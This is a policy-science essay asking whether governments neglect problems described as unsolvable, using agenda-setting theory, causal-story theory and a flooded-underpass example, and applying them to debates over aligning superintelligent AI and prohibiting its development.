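# Do policymakers neglect problems described as unsolvable? Agenda-setting evidence and the case of AI risk

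## What it takes for a problem to reach the policy agenda

Agenda setting is the process through which some problems get a government's attention while others, often just as serious, do not. Research on it starts from the fact that officials have limited time, staff and information. Signé (2026) notes in *From agenda setting to policy adoption* that only some of the problems competing for those resources reach an agenda, and some that do never lead to a policy. *Multiple streams analysis* (Cairney and Zahariadis, 2016) describes an almost unlimited supply of both problems and solutions, of which policymakers consider very few.

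Whether a problem has a solution might affect whether policymakers consider it. This has become a practical concern in the debate over advanced artificial intelligence (AI), where some researchers say that nobody will make the most capable future systems safe in time. They presumably say so because they want governments to act, but it is not clear that such warnings lead to action.

### Three agendas

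Suppose an underpass in a small town floods whenever it rains hard. Drivers complain and take a longer route. One winter, firefighters pull a man out of a submerged car, the local paper prints the photograph, and people talk about little else for two weeks. The underpass is now on the public agenda, the set of issues that the public and the media are discussing at a given time, even if the town government has done nothing about it yet.

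A problem reaches the governmental agenda when officials start paying it serious attention. An underpass that floods gets there, for instance, when the roads committee asks the town engineer for a report and then questions her about it. Maricopa Community Colleges' open textbook *Agendas and Agenda Setting* quotes a similar definition from the political scientist John Kingdon, though he was defining the word "agenda" on its own. The decision agenda is the shorter list of subjects up for a decision, such as a vote or a rule. The underpass joins that list when the council puts the purchase of a pump on the order paper for March.

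An issue can stall at any stage. It can also skip the first one, since officials spend a good deal of time on matters that no newspaper covers. The two later agendas seem to have different entry requirements. According to a training sheet from Cochrane, a network that reviews health research, a pressing problem or a change in politics can put a subject on the governmental agenda, but the subject reaches the decision agenda when somebody joins problem, proposal and politics into a single package. So a problem with no remedy could in principle get speeches, hearings and an inquiry, but never a vote. The claim that governments ignore unsolvable problems is therefore unclear unless it specifies which agenda it refers to.

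### Conditions and problems

For years before the rescue, the flooded underpass was what Kingdon calls a condition, meaning a bad state of affairs that people put up with. It later became a problem, which Kingdon says happens to conditions "when we come to believe that we should do something about them" (quoted in Knaggård, 2013, *Framing the Problem*).

Kingdon identified three things that alert people to a condition. The first is an indicator, a number that somebody routinely measures, such as days of closure per year. The second is a focusing event, which is sudden and visible, such as the rescue. The third is feedback on existing policy, such as a report that the drain the town laid ten years ago has silted up. Comparison also draws attention to a condition, because the town looks worse if the next town keeps its underpass dry.

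Knaggård thinks this account gives people too small a role. She argues that somebody has to tell a story in which numbers and storms add up to a political problem, and she calls this person a knowledge broker. Her case is Swedish and international climate policy from 1975 to 2007, in which scientists told politicians that human emissions were warming the planet and threatened societies. One of these scientists was the meteorologist Bert Bolin, who had strong connections to Sweden's Social Democratic government. The story implied that emissions should fall but did not specify how, and some of the people telling it deliberately avoided recommending policies.

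The climate case shows that a condition can become a political problem when there is a general direction for action but no finished remedy. But under Kingdon's definition, a condition becomes a problem only when people believe they should do something about it, and most people do not believe they should do what they are sure they cannot do. A councillor who is convinced that nothing will ever keep people safe in the underpass may go back to thinking of the floods as weather. If so, calling a problem unsolvable weakens the case for particular proposals and may also undo the belief that there is a problem for government at all.

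### Kingdon's multiple streams framework

Kingdon set out his account in *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984). He had studied the US federal government through panel interviews, returning to informants over time. Mucciaroni, in a chapter on the framework's origins, reports that more than 240 people took part, most of them working on transport or health.

Kingdon rejected the textbook view of policymaking at the time, in which a politician identifies a problem, civil servants draw up the options, and the politician picks the best one. He based his alternative on the "garbage can" model of Michael Cohen, James March and Johan Olsen, who in 1972 described universities and similar organisations as places where problems, solutions and occasions for choosing are mixed together in no particular order. Kingdon grouped these elements into three "streams" that run largely independently.

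The problem stream contains the conditions that people are trying to get officials to treat as problems. The policy stream contains proposals. Specialists in agencies, universities, budget offices and interest groups circulate these among themselves, object to them and revise them, usually for years. Cairney and Zahariadis list the tests that a proposal has to pass to survive:

- it would work if someone implemented it (technical feasibility);
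- it fits the values of the specialists in the field;
- its likely costs are tolerable;
- the public, or the part of it that matters here, would accept it;
- elected decision-makers have a reasonable chance of being receptive.

The politics stream covers whatever gives those decision-makers a motive to act, such as a shift in the national mood, pressure from organised groups or a change of government.

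Major change needs a problem, a ready proposal and favourable politics at the same time. A policy window is a short period in which the three can be joined. In the town, the rescue or the election of a council keen to spend on roads might open one. The person who joins them is called a policy entrepreneur, someone who spends time, money or reputation to attach a proposal to a problem. The engineer could be one if she has had a pump design since the last flood and spends her evenings persuading councillors that it would solve this one.

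Public attention moves on in weeks, but a workable proposal for major change can take years or decades to develop, so a policy entrepreneur who starts drafting after an event has drawn attention to a problem is probably too late. *Three habits of successful policy entrepreneurs* (Cairney, 2018) therefore describes politics as established solutions chasing problems, and advises entrepreneurs to have their solutions ready beforehand. Kingdon went further, arguing that officials seldom dwell on an issue for which no solution is available. The case that policymakers neglect problems described as unsolvable starts from this claim.

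Kingdon's interviews are good evidence of how insiders explain what they paid attention to, but poor evidence of how often the availability of a solution was decisive. Participants tend to remember a policy fight as tidier than it was. Kingdon's interviewees also came from one country, with an unusually fragmented system of government, and mostly from two fields of policy.

Researchers have since applied the framework well beyond Washington. Cairney and Zahariadis report a review that found 311 meaningful applications between 2000 and 2014, covering at least 65 countries. However, this many applications does not mean the framework has been well tested. In *Multiple Streams and Policy Ambiguity*, DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis found 3,459 journal articles from 2014 to 2022 that cited Kingdon's book or the standard handbook chapters on the framework, but only 334 that seriously applied it.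 They also repeat an earlier complaint that researchers use the same terms but define them differently. Cairney, who admires the framework, thinks its success rests on "shaky foundations" because its metaphors can be made to fit almost anything. Kingdon's claims are best treated as well-informed hypotheses, some of which later researchers have tried to test.

### Technical alignment and superintelligence

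Technical alignment is the engineering task of making an AI system reliably do what its developers and users intend. Developers train modern AI systems on examples and feedback instead of programming their behaviour line by line, and then test the result. A system can therefore pass every test and still behave badly in a situation that nobody thought to try. Superintelligence means AI that exceeds human ability in nearly all cognitive tasks. Nobody has shown how people can check such a system's work when it understands that work better than they do. Some researchers conclude that technical alignment of superintelligent systems will not be achieved before somebody builds one, and others disagree. The answer depends on how fast alignment research and AI development proceed, and a government could in principle change either speed.

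### Four meanings of "unsolvable"

People who call a problem unsolvable can mean different things. Under Kingdon's tests, for example, a proposal can fail on feasibility, cost or acceptability. Cairney distinguishes more simply between technical feasibility (the remedy would work as intended) and political feasibility (enough people in the relevant networks would accept it). For this report's question, it helps to divide "unsolvable" into four claims.

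| The claim | The underpass | Advanced AI |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody has found a solution yet | The engineer cannot work out where the water gets in | Researchers have no method that they trust to align a superintelligent system |
| The solution costs too much | A new storm drain would swallow the roads budget for six years | Adequate safety work would take more money or delay than developers and governments will bear |
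| No technical solution is possible | The road lies so low that no drain or pump could cope with a cloudburst | No method could ever make such a system reliably do what people intend |
| No political solution is possible | The council will never agree on any remedy | Rival companies and states will never agree to hold back |

One of these claims can be true while another is false. If the third is true of the underpass and no pump will ever keep it dry, the council can still put a gate across it so that nobody drowns. Whether the problem counts as solvable depends on whether one describes it as water in the underpass or as people in the water. The same is true of AI. If the problem is how to build a superintelligent system that does what people intend, a proof that this is impossible would mean the problem has no solution. If the problem is how to avoid the harm that such a system might do,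 then not building it is also a solution, and it requires no breakthrough in alignment. This could mean a pause, which stops development for a time or until conditions are met, or a prohibition, which makes development unlawful with no fixed end. Either would need political agreement, so they are obvious options for a person who accepts the third claim and rejects the fourth, but not for a person who accepts both.

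A solution can also be technically easy but politically unworkable. For example, a cheap drain might fix the underpass but have to cross land owned by a neighbouring council, which refuses. The feasibility of a remedy also depends on where it is applied. Cairney and Zahariadis describe a comparison of privatisation in Britain, France and Germany in which technical feasibility was less of an obstacle in British telecoms than in British rail, though the broad policy was the same.

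The first and third claims are the easiest to confuse, although "not yet" is a reason to fund research and "never" is a reason to stop. A researcher who tells a committee that no known method works is only claiming "not yet", but a tired legislator may well hear "never". The second claim is partly a judgement about priorities, since spending six years of the roads budget looks absurd before the rescue but perhaps less absurd after a death.

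### Four possible results

Four main things could happen to a problem's place on the three agendas when credible people call it unsolvable.

The first is neglect, in which the council hears that no pump will work, takes the item off its agenda and moves on to the library roof. The problem becomes a condition again. For AI, neglect would mean that warnings about the difficulty of alignment are followed by a larger drop in hearings, bills and official statements about the risk than the ordinary fading of interest would explain.

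Another possibility is redirection, in which policymakers judge one remedy hopeless and shift their attention to another for the same problem. The council gives up on pumps and votes to close the road. In the case of AI, policymakers might turn from funding alignment research to a prohibition. Total attention to the problem need not fall, so a researcher who counted only mentions of alignment would mistake redirection for neglect.

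Governments may also proceed with partial measures. The council buys a depth gauge, a warning light and perhaps a small pump that can handle ordinary rain, though nobody thinks these solve the problem. Political scientists call this approach incrementalism, which means making policy through small, revisable changes to what exists, without a full solution. Requiring AI developers to test their systems and report accidents would be an example.

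Finally, opponents of action can use the claim that a problem is unsolvable. A councillor who never wanted to spend money on the underpass may say, with apparent regret, that nothing would make any difference. Such a futility claim can serve agenda denial, the tactics opponents use to keep an issue from serious consideration. If it succeeds, the outcome looks just like neglect, although it results from a campaign rather than discouragement. Researchers who sincerely believe that alignment will not arrive in time are therefore in an awkward position, because people who want no regulation at all can quote them.

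These results can occur together. A statement that alignment is hopeless could raise public support for a prohibition and prompt a regulator to issue a few reporting rules, but the prohibition itself might still not get a vote.

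## The case that problems without a solution are neglected

Most students of agenda setting would probably expect problems without a solution to be neglected. Suppose a town council has one free evening this month. The library roof leaks and a roofer has sent a quote, while nobody knows what to do about the underpass. Spending the evening on the roof is sensible, even if the underpass is more dangerous.

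### Which agenda Kingdon meant

Kingdon wrote that the streams come together when "a problem is recognized, a solution is available" and the political climate favours change. People often quote this as the condition for reaching "the agenda" without saying which agenda they mean, and some summaries turn it into a rule that a problem with no solution cannot get political attention at all. Even Signé's careful review describes a policy as being "adopted onto the agenda" when the streams converge, which conflates getting a hearing with getting a decision.

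Kingdon argued that a ready alternative improves a subject's chance of rising on the governmental agenda, but improves its chance of reaching the decision agenda far more. Without one, a subject may hold officials' interest for a while but will rarely come up for a decision.

For the decision agenda, the claim that problems without a solution are neglected is close to true by definition, because anything that reaches a vote has some proposal with it. In response to a flood, for example, a councillor can vote on a pump, a gate or a consultant's contract. The open question is how good the proposal has to be.

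Cairney and Zahariadis make a stronger claim than Kingdon. They suggest that rising and sustained attention "may only occur when policymakers know that a solution already exists", and they admit that this is partly counter-intuitive. Their claim is about attention itself, and therefore about the governmental agenda. If they are right, a legislature that came to believe nobody could align a superintelligent system would soon stop holding hearings on the problem. If only Kingdon's claim is right, the hearings could go on for years.

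Later versions of the framework differ on how early a solution has to appear. Signé describes a 2015 model by Nicole Herweg and colleagues with two steps. In the first, policy entrepreneurs join a problem to the policy stream, which produces a proposal. In the second, they and their political allies try to get the proposal adopted. In a 2024 revision by Øvald, the first step ends in a commitment to act, while the proposal is still unfinished. On Øvald's account, a government can therefore promise to deal with a problem that looks unsolvable before anyone has worked out how.

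### Wildavsky's definition of a problem

The American political scientist Aaron Wildavsky argued in *Policy Analysis is What Information Systems are Not* (1979) that a problem in policy analysis "cannot exist apart from a proposed solution", and that the solution needs an organisation with incentives to carry it out. "A difficulty is not necessarily a problem", he wrote. Whether it is one depends on what a person can do about it and whether trying is worth the effort. He called his own inability to go to Mars "not a problem but a longing to overcome my limitations". He also did not count his inability to explain how the tides influence the stock market as a problem, unless he had some hypothesis about how to affect the link between them.

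Wildavsky required that people be able to act, whereas Kingdon required only that they believe they should. Applied strictly, Wildavsky's definition excludes unsolvable problems, so the council's wet road would no longer count as a problem once everyone accepted that no pump would work.

However, Wildavsky was describing what policy analysts ought to do. He thought their task was to create problems worth solving. An official who took his advice would ignore hopeless difficulties, but his advice is not evidence that officials do ignore them.

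His definition is also broader than it looks. Governments pay for research into diseases that no doctor can cure, and Wildavsky could reply that research counts as something to do. If so, "nobody has found a solution yet" does not turn a problem back into a mere difficulty. Only the claim that no solution is possible would do that, and perhaps not even that claim, because a different organisation may be able to do something else. A space agency could work on reaching Mars even though a Berkeley professor could not. Wildavsky wanted analysts to look for problems "solvable by specific organizations in a particular arena of action". An energy ministry does not know how to align a superintelligent system, but it may well be able to refuse electricity to a data centre.

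### The garbage can model

Kingdon took his streams from Cohen, March and Olsen's *A Garbage Can Model of Organizational Choice* (1972). The model includes a computer simulation, so we can work out what its rules do to a problem that demands too much effort. It was meant to describe what they called organised anarchies, where people have inconsistent goals, do not really understand how the organisation gets its results, and drift in and out of decisions.

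The simulation has choices, problems and decision-makers. A choice is an occasion when the organisation is expected to decide something, such as whether to sign a contract or whom to hire. Problems become attached to choices, as when a dispute about teaching loads takes over a meeting about a new appointment. Decision-makers supply energy, which is roughly time and effort.

Each run has ten choices, twenty problems and ten decision-makers, and lasts twenty periods. One choice and two problems arrive in each of the first ten periods. In every period the program applies four rules:

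1. Each problem attaches to at most one choice. Among those open to it, it goes to the one that looked closest to a decision at the end of the previous period.
2. Each decision-maker gives all of that period's energy to a single choice, again the one that looked closest to a decision.
3. The program multiplies this energy by 0.6, the "solution coefficient", which stands for how well the available solutions turn effort into results.
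4. A choice needs as much energy as all the problems attached to it put together. Once it has received that much, the organisation makes the decision.

A decision can come about by resolution, oversight or flight. Suppose the council has to pass its roads budget. In resolution, the council spends three meetings on the flooding in the underpass and then funds a pump that works. In oversight, it passes the budget quickly, before anyone has brought up the flooding. In flight, the flooding holds up the budget for three meetings, until the people pressing for a fix decide that the regional transport plan is a better place to raise it. The council then passes the budget the same evening without solving the flooding.

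Cohen and colleagues simulated 324 combinations of organisational structure, workload and order of arrival. On average, the organisations made all but one of their ten choices but left 12.3 of their twenty problems unsolved. Only 40% of completed choices resolved any problem, and this slightly overstates resolution because it includes choices where some problems moved elsewhere and the organisation solved the rest. The figure was 26% where any problem could attach to any choice, and 58% where each problem could attach to only one.

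The organisations always had 66 units of usable energy over a run (5.5 units a period for twenty periods, multiplied by 0.6). The workload varied because the problems became harder.

| Load | Energy needed per problem | Energy needed for all twenty | Completed choices that resolved problems | Periods that problems spent attached to choices (total) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light | 1.1 | 22 | 55% | 114.9 |
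| Moderate | 2.2 | 44 | 30% | 204.3 |
| Heavy | 3.3 | 66 | 36% | 211.1 |

Even the heaviest load that Cohen and colleagues simulated only equalled the energy available, so no problem required more effort than the organisation had. Within any one run, all the problems were also equally hard. People who cite the model as evidence about unsolvable problems are therefore extrapolating.

The rules still allow a reasonable guess about what would happen if one problem needed 100 units of energy and the organisation had only 66 in total. The organisation could not make any choice to which this problem was attached. Decision-makers who could take part in other choices would put their energy into those, because they would look closer to a decision. The problem would also move whenever another choice open to it looked closer to a decision. The choice it left would become easy again, and the organisation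 would complete it by flight. If the decision-makers had no other choice to work on, they would keep using energy without reaching a decision.

This looks like the universities that Cohen and colleagues describe, where a simple choice becomes almost impossible to make "until the problems drift off to another arena". Nobody solves the problem, but it keeps coming up at meetings, which does not look much like neglect. The last column of the table supports this reading, since problems spent nearly twice as long attached to choices under the heavy load as under the light one. Cohen and colleagues remark that decision-makers in such an organisation would feel they were always working on the same problems, mostly without results.

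The simulation does contain something closer to neglect, called problem latency. A problem is latent when part of the organisation recognises it but nobody considers it relevant to any available choice. This is quite like a subject that is on the governmental agenda but never reaches the decision agenda. But the main cause of latency in the simulation was restricted access, meaning rules about which problems people could raise at which choices. For example, a flooded underpass might be latent because the only meeting this month is about libraries, even if a good pump is available.

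The model leaves out too much to settle whether policymakers neglect problems without solutions. Its percentages come from a Fortran simulation, not from observing governments. The simulation uses one coefficient for all solutions, so it can't represent a problem that lacks a solution while others have one. It also doesn't include people giving up on a problem because an expert calls it hopeless. I doubt the model supports the neglect view much, except on the narrower point that organisations can make nearly all their decisions while solving few of their problems.

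### Credit and blame

A better argument for neglect starts with politicians' incentives. In his introduction to the 2018 reissue of Wildavsky's *The Art and Craft of Policy Analysis*, the political scientist B. Guy Peters writes that advocates of a policy have to promise it will solve the problem. Politics, he says, is "not kind to those who promise only to maybe make things a little better". He adds that advocates often promise benefits they know are unlikely. If Peters is right, a researcher who tells a committee that no known method would work is competing for its time with people who make confident promises about other subjects.

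Politicians also have reason to fear failure. Kent Weaver argued in *The Politics of Blame Avoidance* (1986) that politicians usually care more about avoiding blame than claiming credit, because voters react more strongly to losses than to gains. One strategy he described is to keep a risky choice off the agenda. Politicians have an obvious reason to do this with an unsolvable problem, since they could be blamed for failing to solve it and would have no success to claim.

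Suppose a councillor expects 10 points of credit for a pump that works, 6 points of blame for a pump that fails, and 1 point of blame for doing nothing. If the chance of success is p, buying the pump is worth 10p − 6(1 − p), or 16p − 6, and doing nothing is worth −1. She should buy it if p is above 5/16, or about 31%. After a drowning, the blame for doing nothing might rise to 5 points, and the threshold would fall to 1/16, or about 6%. If the engineer has convinced her that p is zero, she will buy the pump only if she expects more than 6 points of blame for doing nothing.

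So even a councillor who cares only about her reputation may act on a problem she thinks is hopeless, if she expects enough blame for doing nothing. A public declaration that the problem is unsolvable may do most of its damage by reducing that blame, because voters are less likely to punish a council for failing to prevent what they think nobody could have prevented. The declaration would also lower the expected benefit of acting.

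On the other hand, a minister can take credit for a research programme in the year it is announced, while its failure may not become obvious until somebody else has the job. A problem that experts consider hopeless could therefore attract money, at least if the amount is small and the deadline distant. It is unclear how distant the deadline is for AI. Some legislators also care about the result itself, and they may try something with a small chance of working if the harm is large enough.

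### What the view predicts for AI

Suppose that prominent researchers tell a legislature that no one will achieve technical alignment of superintelligent systems in time, and that most legislators believe them. On Kingdon's version of the view, speeches and hearings may continue, but few bills aimed at the danger will reach a vote. Legislators will instead vote on other AI issues for which someone has drafted a remedy, such as labels on synthetic images. On the stronger version in Cairney and Zahariadis, the hearings should become rarer too.

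Some decline in attention would happen anyway, because public interest fades in the way that Anthony Downs modelled in 1972 and that the handbook chapter *Anthony Downs, "Up and Down with Ecology"* (2015) reviews. A low level of attention also proves little by itself, because superintelligence is unfamiliar, technical and remote from most voters' daily lives, and any of these could keep it off an agenda even if a remedy were ready. How people talk about AI seems to matter too. Signé reports a 2024 study by Schiff in which public attention on social media influenced the attention of the US Congress when people discussed the economics of AI, but not when they discussed its ethics. The best test would therefore compare similar accounts of the same danger, some of which call it solvable and some of which do not.

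Attention from officials could also lead to solutions. Once officials care about a subject, they commission reports and fund specialists, who then produce proposals. Subjects with solutions would therefore get more attention even if officials never checked for a solution before taking an interest. This makes it hard for any study that compares issues to show that having a solution attracts attention.

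If legislators accepted that there was no technical fix but kept returning to the danger year after year, that would count against the stronger version but not against Kingdon's. A series of votes on measures to address the danger, which even their sponsors did not expect to work, would count against Kingdon's version. If a committee chair shelved a bill and told colleagues it was because the experts saw no solution, that would be good evidence for neglect, and better than any count of hearings.

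A vote on a prohibition is harder to interpret. It would refute the prediction that despair about alignment ends legislative interest in the danger, but it would also fit Kingdon's claim, because a prohibition is itself an available alternative. If defenders can call whatever legislators voted on the solution, the claim becomes impossible to refute. Deciding beforehand what counts as a solution avoids this. One reasonable rule, close to Kingdon's test of technical feasibility, is that a measure counts only if specialists expect it to prevent most of the harm once implemented. A prohibition might pass or fail that test, depending on whether specialists think governments could enforce it. A duty to report accidents would fail. If the neglect view is correct, a legislature that heard alignment was hopeless would rarely spend months debating and passing such a duty because of the danger from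 superintelligence.

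## How stories about causes turn misfortune into responsibility

Suppose the council has given up on using pumps to stop the underpass flooding, and then someone discovers that the roads department lowered the road there in 1998 to let taller lorries through. The town is no closer to a remedy, but it now has someone to hold responsible, and the flooding seems less like a natural misfortune.

The American political scientist Deborah Stone argued in *Causal Stories and the Formation of Policy Agendas* (*Political Science Quarterly*, 1989) that difficult conditions get onto the political agenda when people stop attributing them to nature, accident or fate and start attributing them to something humans control. A causal story is an account of what or who caused a harm, and so of who could prevent it. She thought that political actors compose these stories deliberately, to win support. Her theory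 matters for problems described as unsolvable because people can agree on who is causing a harm long before anyone has a technical remedy for it.

### Four types of cause

Stone sorted causal stories by asking whether anybody guided the action that led to the harm, and whether anybody intended the consequences.

| | Intended consequences | Unintended consequences |
|---|---|---|
| Guided action | Intentional cause: an assault, or a conspiracy that works | Inadvertent cause: side effects, carelessness, neglect |
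| Unguided action | Mechanical cause: a machine, or an official following orders, that carries out someone else's will | Accidental cause: weather, earthquakes, machines that run amok |

The mechanical type covers things with no will of their own that people have, in Stone's words, "designed, programmed, or trained" to produce a result. The open-textbook chapter *Developing Causal Stories*, which quotes this phrase, also includes in this type officials who apply a policy strictly instead of using their own discretion.

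People can often fit the same event into more than one cell. In 2018, for example, Hawaii sent residents a false warning of an incoming ballistic missile. A person had made the mistake, but officials blamed the delay in correcting it on a flaw in the alert system.

Each type of cause implies a different response. Victims of an accident can expect sympathy and perhaps relief money. Victims of carelessness can demand compensation and better precautions, and victims of intentional harm can demand that somebody stop or face punishment. Stone therefore expected reformers to move the explanation of a harm towards intent, and the people they accuse to claim that it was a side effect or, preferably, an accident.

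### Deaths at work in Pittsburgh

One of Stone's examples is the campaign over industrial accidents in the United States. The law at the time came largely from an 1842 Massachusetts case, in which a railway engineer named Farwell sued his employer after a switchman's carelessness derailed his train. Chief Justice Lemuel Shaw ruled against him, reasoning that a worker accepted the ordinary risks of the job, including careless colleagues, unless he and his employer had agreed otherwise. Courts could also reject a claim if the worker had been careless himself. The cost of most accidents therefore fell on injured workers and their families.

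Crystal Eastman, a young lawyer, went to Pittsburgh in 1907 to investigate these accidents. She counted 526 deaths at work in the surrounding county in one year and tried to establish who had been at fault in each. Her reasoning was close to Stone's theory. She wrote that society would have no grounds to interfere if most of the dead had been fools who ignored every precaution, but that it would have grounds if many had died because employers cared too little about safety. She concluded that employers were to blame for many of the deaths.

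The law was also part of Eastman's story. *Editor's Forward* (Kellogg and Eastman, 1910), the foreword to her book *Work Accidents and the Law*, described immigrants to Pittsburgh as entering a "region of law-made anarchy" in regard to industrial hazards, while nearly every country in modern Europe had updated its statutes. The legal historian Ranney writes that reformers of the period relied on statistics and deductive reasoning, but also on stories that made middle-class Americans see the human suffering, Eastman's above all.

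In Stone's terms, Eastman moved the deaths from an inadvertent cause, workers' carelessness, to an intentional one, employers' refusal to provide safe machines and conditions. Stone noted that people usually credit the book with triggering the state workers' compensation laws, which most states had passed by 1920. Under these laws a widow had to show little more than that her husband's accident had happened at work, regardless of whether he, a colleague or the company was at fault.

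Injured workers and bereaved families gained fairly reliable payments, and the new compensation boards gained authority. Employers had to pay for accidents they could previously have blamed on the victim. However, they escaped most negligence suits, because workers generally gave up the right to sue. Employers also seem to have recovered part of the cost by paying non-union workers less.

The legislatures made guilt irrelevant and treated deaths as a predictable cost of running a mill, so they didn't really adopt Eastman's story about guilty employers. Stone saw that statistics can help reformers in this way. Managers could expect some men to die the next year without knowing which ones, and it is hard to describe a death as fate when the company has budgeted for it.

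### Where arguments about AI risk fit

AI developers design, program and train their systems to produce certain results, which resembles Stone's definition of a mechanical cause. If technical alignment succeeds, the definition fits, and whoever directs the system is responsible for what it does. The investor Marc Andreessen described all AI this way in *Why AI Will Save the World* (2023), as "built by people, owned by people, used by people, controlled by people".

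If technical alignment fails, the AI system is a machine that has run amok, and Stone put such machines in the same category as earthquakes. The claim that no one can align a superintelligent system therefore makes the danger sound like fate, at least if the story about its causes begins with the system.

The story can also begin earlier, with the decision to build the system. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, two of the most pessimistic writers on alignment, called their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They think current methods offer no hope of aligning a superintelligent system, but their title presents the decision to build one as the cause of the disaster. A public statement of October 2025 calling for a prohibition also places the cause in a human decision, noting that many leading AI companies have "the stated goal of building superintelligence". In both stories the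 companies guide the action but do not want the disaster, so both belong in the inadvertent cell. Both also suggest a ban as the remedy.

Some critics want to classify harm from AI companies as intentional. *Developing Causal Stories* applies that label when somebody knowingly caused harm, and its examples include cigarette makers who kept selling their products after receiving evidence that they were dangerous. Critics can cite several statements by AI executives. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, told a US Senate subcommittee in May 2023 that his worst fear was that "the field, the technology, the industry" would cause significant harm to the world. Two weeks later he signed a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, also signed it, and in September 2025 he put the chance of things going really badly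 at 25%.

The comparison with tobacco is imperfect because the cigarette companies hid what they knew, whereas Altman and Amodei gave their warnings in public, and Altman asked the senators for regulation. Knowing about a risk is also different from knowing about a harm. Eastman had 526 deaths to investigate, but nobody can count the victims of a system that does not exist yet, and Amodei's 25% is a personal judgement. "Reckless" is probably the strongest charge that fits, and recklessness falls between two of Stone's cells.

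A deliberate attack using AI would clearly be an intentional cause. In the Bletchley Declaration of November 2023, 28 countries and the European Union warned of catastrophic harm, "either deliberate or unintentional", arising from the capabilities of the most advanced models. This wording covers both columns of Stone's table, and it traces the harm to capabilities without saying who is responsible. The UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, was less cautious when he addressed the Security Council that July. He told a story of neglect, with governments among the causes. He pointed out that the creators of generative AI had themselves warned of catastrophic risks, and said that governments would be "derelict" in their responsibilities if they did nothing.

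The claim that nobody can stop the race to build superintelligence shifts the cause from human choice back towards fate. Six days after his Senate testimony, Altman and two colleagues called the technology "inherently part of the technological path we are on" in *Governance of superintelligence*, and argued that stopping it would be difficult and risky because its benefits were so large, its cost was falling and more groups were building it. The AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton applied similar reasoning to his own work that month, when he told the *New York Times* that he consoled himself with "the normal excuse" that somebody else would have done it if he had not. Amodei took a middle position in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), writing that "we can't stop the bus, but we can steer it". On that view, companies are responsible for how they build AI, but not for the fact that somebody builds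 it.

A race consists entirely of people making decisions, so it is less like an earthquake than like what Stone called complex causes, in which harm results from the interaction of many people or institutions. She thought such explanations were often accurate but of little use in politics, because they identify nobody to hold responsible and no obvious place to intervene. The March 2023 open letter asking for a six-month pause had this difficulty. The letter described AI laboratories as "locked in an out-of-control race", which suggests that no single laboratory could leave, and then asked all of them to stop together. Opponents of regulation can use the same description to argue that no law would help.

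### Does a new story come before new attention?

Stone's evidence was mostly historical. Besides Eastman, she cited Ralph Nader, who blamed car makers for deaths that people had attributed to bad driving, and Rachel Carson, who blamed pesticides for the loss of wildlife. These are all successes, so they don't show how many other writers found somebody to blame and were ignored.

The timing in Eastman's case also fits the theory poorly. Congress had passed a compensation law for some federal workers in 1908, and New York had set up a commission on the subject in 1909 and appointed Eastman to it, all before her book came out. She and Kellogg pointed out that reformers also had European statutes to copy. Kingdon's account could explain the reform equally well, as an available solution being matched to a recognised problem.

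Causal stories can also result from politics. In *The powers of problem definition*, Weiss (1989) examined how one definition of the government paperwork problem replaced another. She concluded that problem definition leads into policymaking, forms part of it and is one of its outcomes. A researcher who finds a new causal story in a hearing record therefore can't assume that it led to the hearing. Committee staff may have developed it to justify a bill they already wanted.

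The Narrative Policy Framework is an attempt to study such stories more systematically. Shanahan et al. (2018) describe its central question as whether narratives play an important role in the policy process. Researchers have used it, for example, to count the heroes, villains and victims in documents by supporters and opponents of fracking. These counts show how each side argues, but to learn whether anyone listened, researchers would also need dated measures of attention.

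*The Decline of the Death Penalty and the Discovery of Innocence* (2008), by Frank Baumgartner, Suzanna De Boef and Amber Boydstun, is probably the best evidence on whether a new story about causes comes before political change. They coded decades of *New York Times* coverage and found a shift towards wrongful convictions, and so towards errors by police, prosecutors and courts. Changes in the tone of coverage helped to predict later changes in public opinion and in the number of death sentences, even after controlling for the murder rate. This suggests that a new story can come first, although DNA tests were exonerating prisoners in the same years, and jurors could have learned from those cases directly. The study also measured opinion and sentencing more than legislators' attention.

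An experiment can at least control the order of events. Thorson and Pralle (2024), in *Stories of Policy Success and Failure*, report an unpublished pilot in which 398 Americans each read a mock newspaper article on an existing policy in child health, education or the environment. The article presented the policy as either a success or a failure. Readers of the failure stories trusted the government less to handle the issue, by about 0.45 points on a five-point scale. But they rated the issue as no more important than the other readers did, and were no more willing to help a group working on it. (The abstract seems to have lost a "not" on this point, but the results are clear.)

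This result counts slightly against Stone's theory, because readers blamed the government more without caring more about the problem. But the test was weak. With about 200 people in each group, the pilot could easily have missed a small effect, and readers rated all three issues at around 4 out of 5 for importance, which left limited room for a rise. The articles also compared failure with success, whereas a closer test of Stone's theory would describe the same harm to everybody and vary only whether nature or a company had caused it.

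Stone accepted that politics limits what a causal story can do. She expected a story to be more likely to succeed if its advocates were prominent and had access to the media, if it suited common values and the national mood, and if it did not call for a radical redistribution of wealth or power. A story that blames AI companies fits the first condition well, since some of the field's best-known scientists tell it, but fits the last badly if the remedy is to forbid some of the world's richest companies from building what they have promised their investors.

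Governments also act on harms that nobody caused, such as asteroid impacts. In 2005 Congress told NASA to find 90% of the near-Earth objects at least 140 metres across. Stone's defenders could reply that failing to look for them would be negligent, but by that reasoning any problem on the agenda could count as having a human cause. The asteroid case better fits a more modest version of the theory, in which people need to believe that somebody can do something about a harm, and showing that somebody caused it is one good way to persuade them. On this version, blaming AI companies would help mainly because a government can order a company to stop.

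## The case that despair over a technical fix leads to prohibition

Some of those most pessimistic about technical alignment think the danger from superintelligence has a simple solution. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that spent most of its history on alignment research, now argues that "we're nowhere near ready, so we shouldn't build it" (MIRI, 2024). If legislators reason the same way, despair over alignment will lead them to pursue a ban instead of neglecting the problem.

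Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, thinks many people outside the field do reason this way. In *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough*, an article for *TIME*, Yudkowsky (2023) wrote that friends had told him that when such people first hear advanced AI might cause human extinction, they say maybe we should not build it, then. He found this saner than anything he had heard from the industry in 20 years. The report is second-hand and covers an unknown number of people, but it shows that people can move quickly from despair to prohibition.

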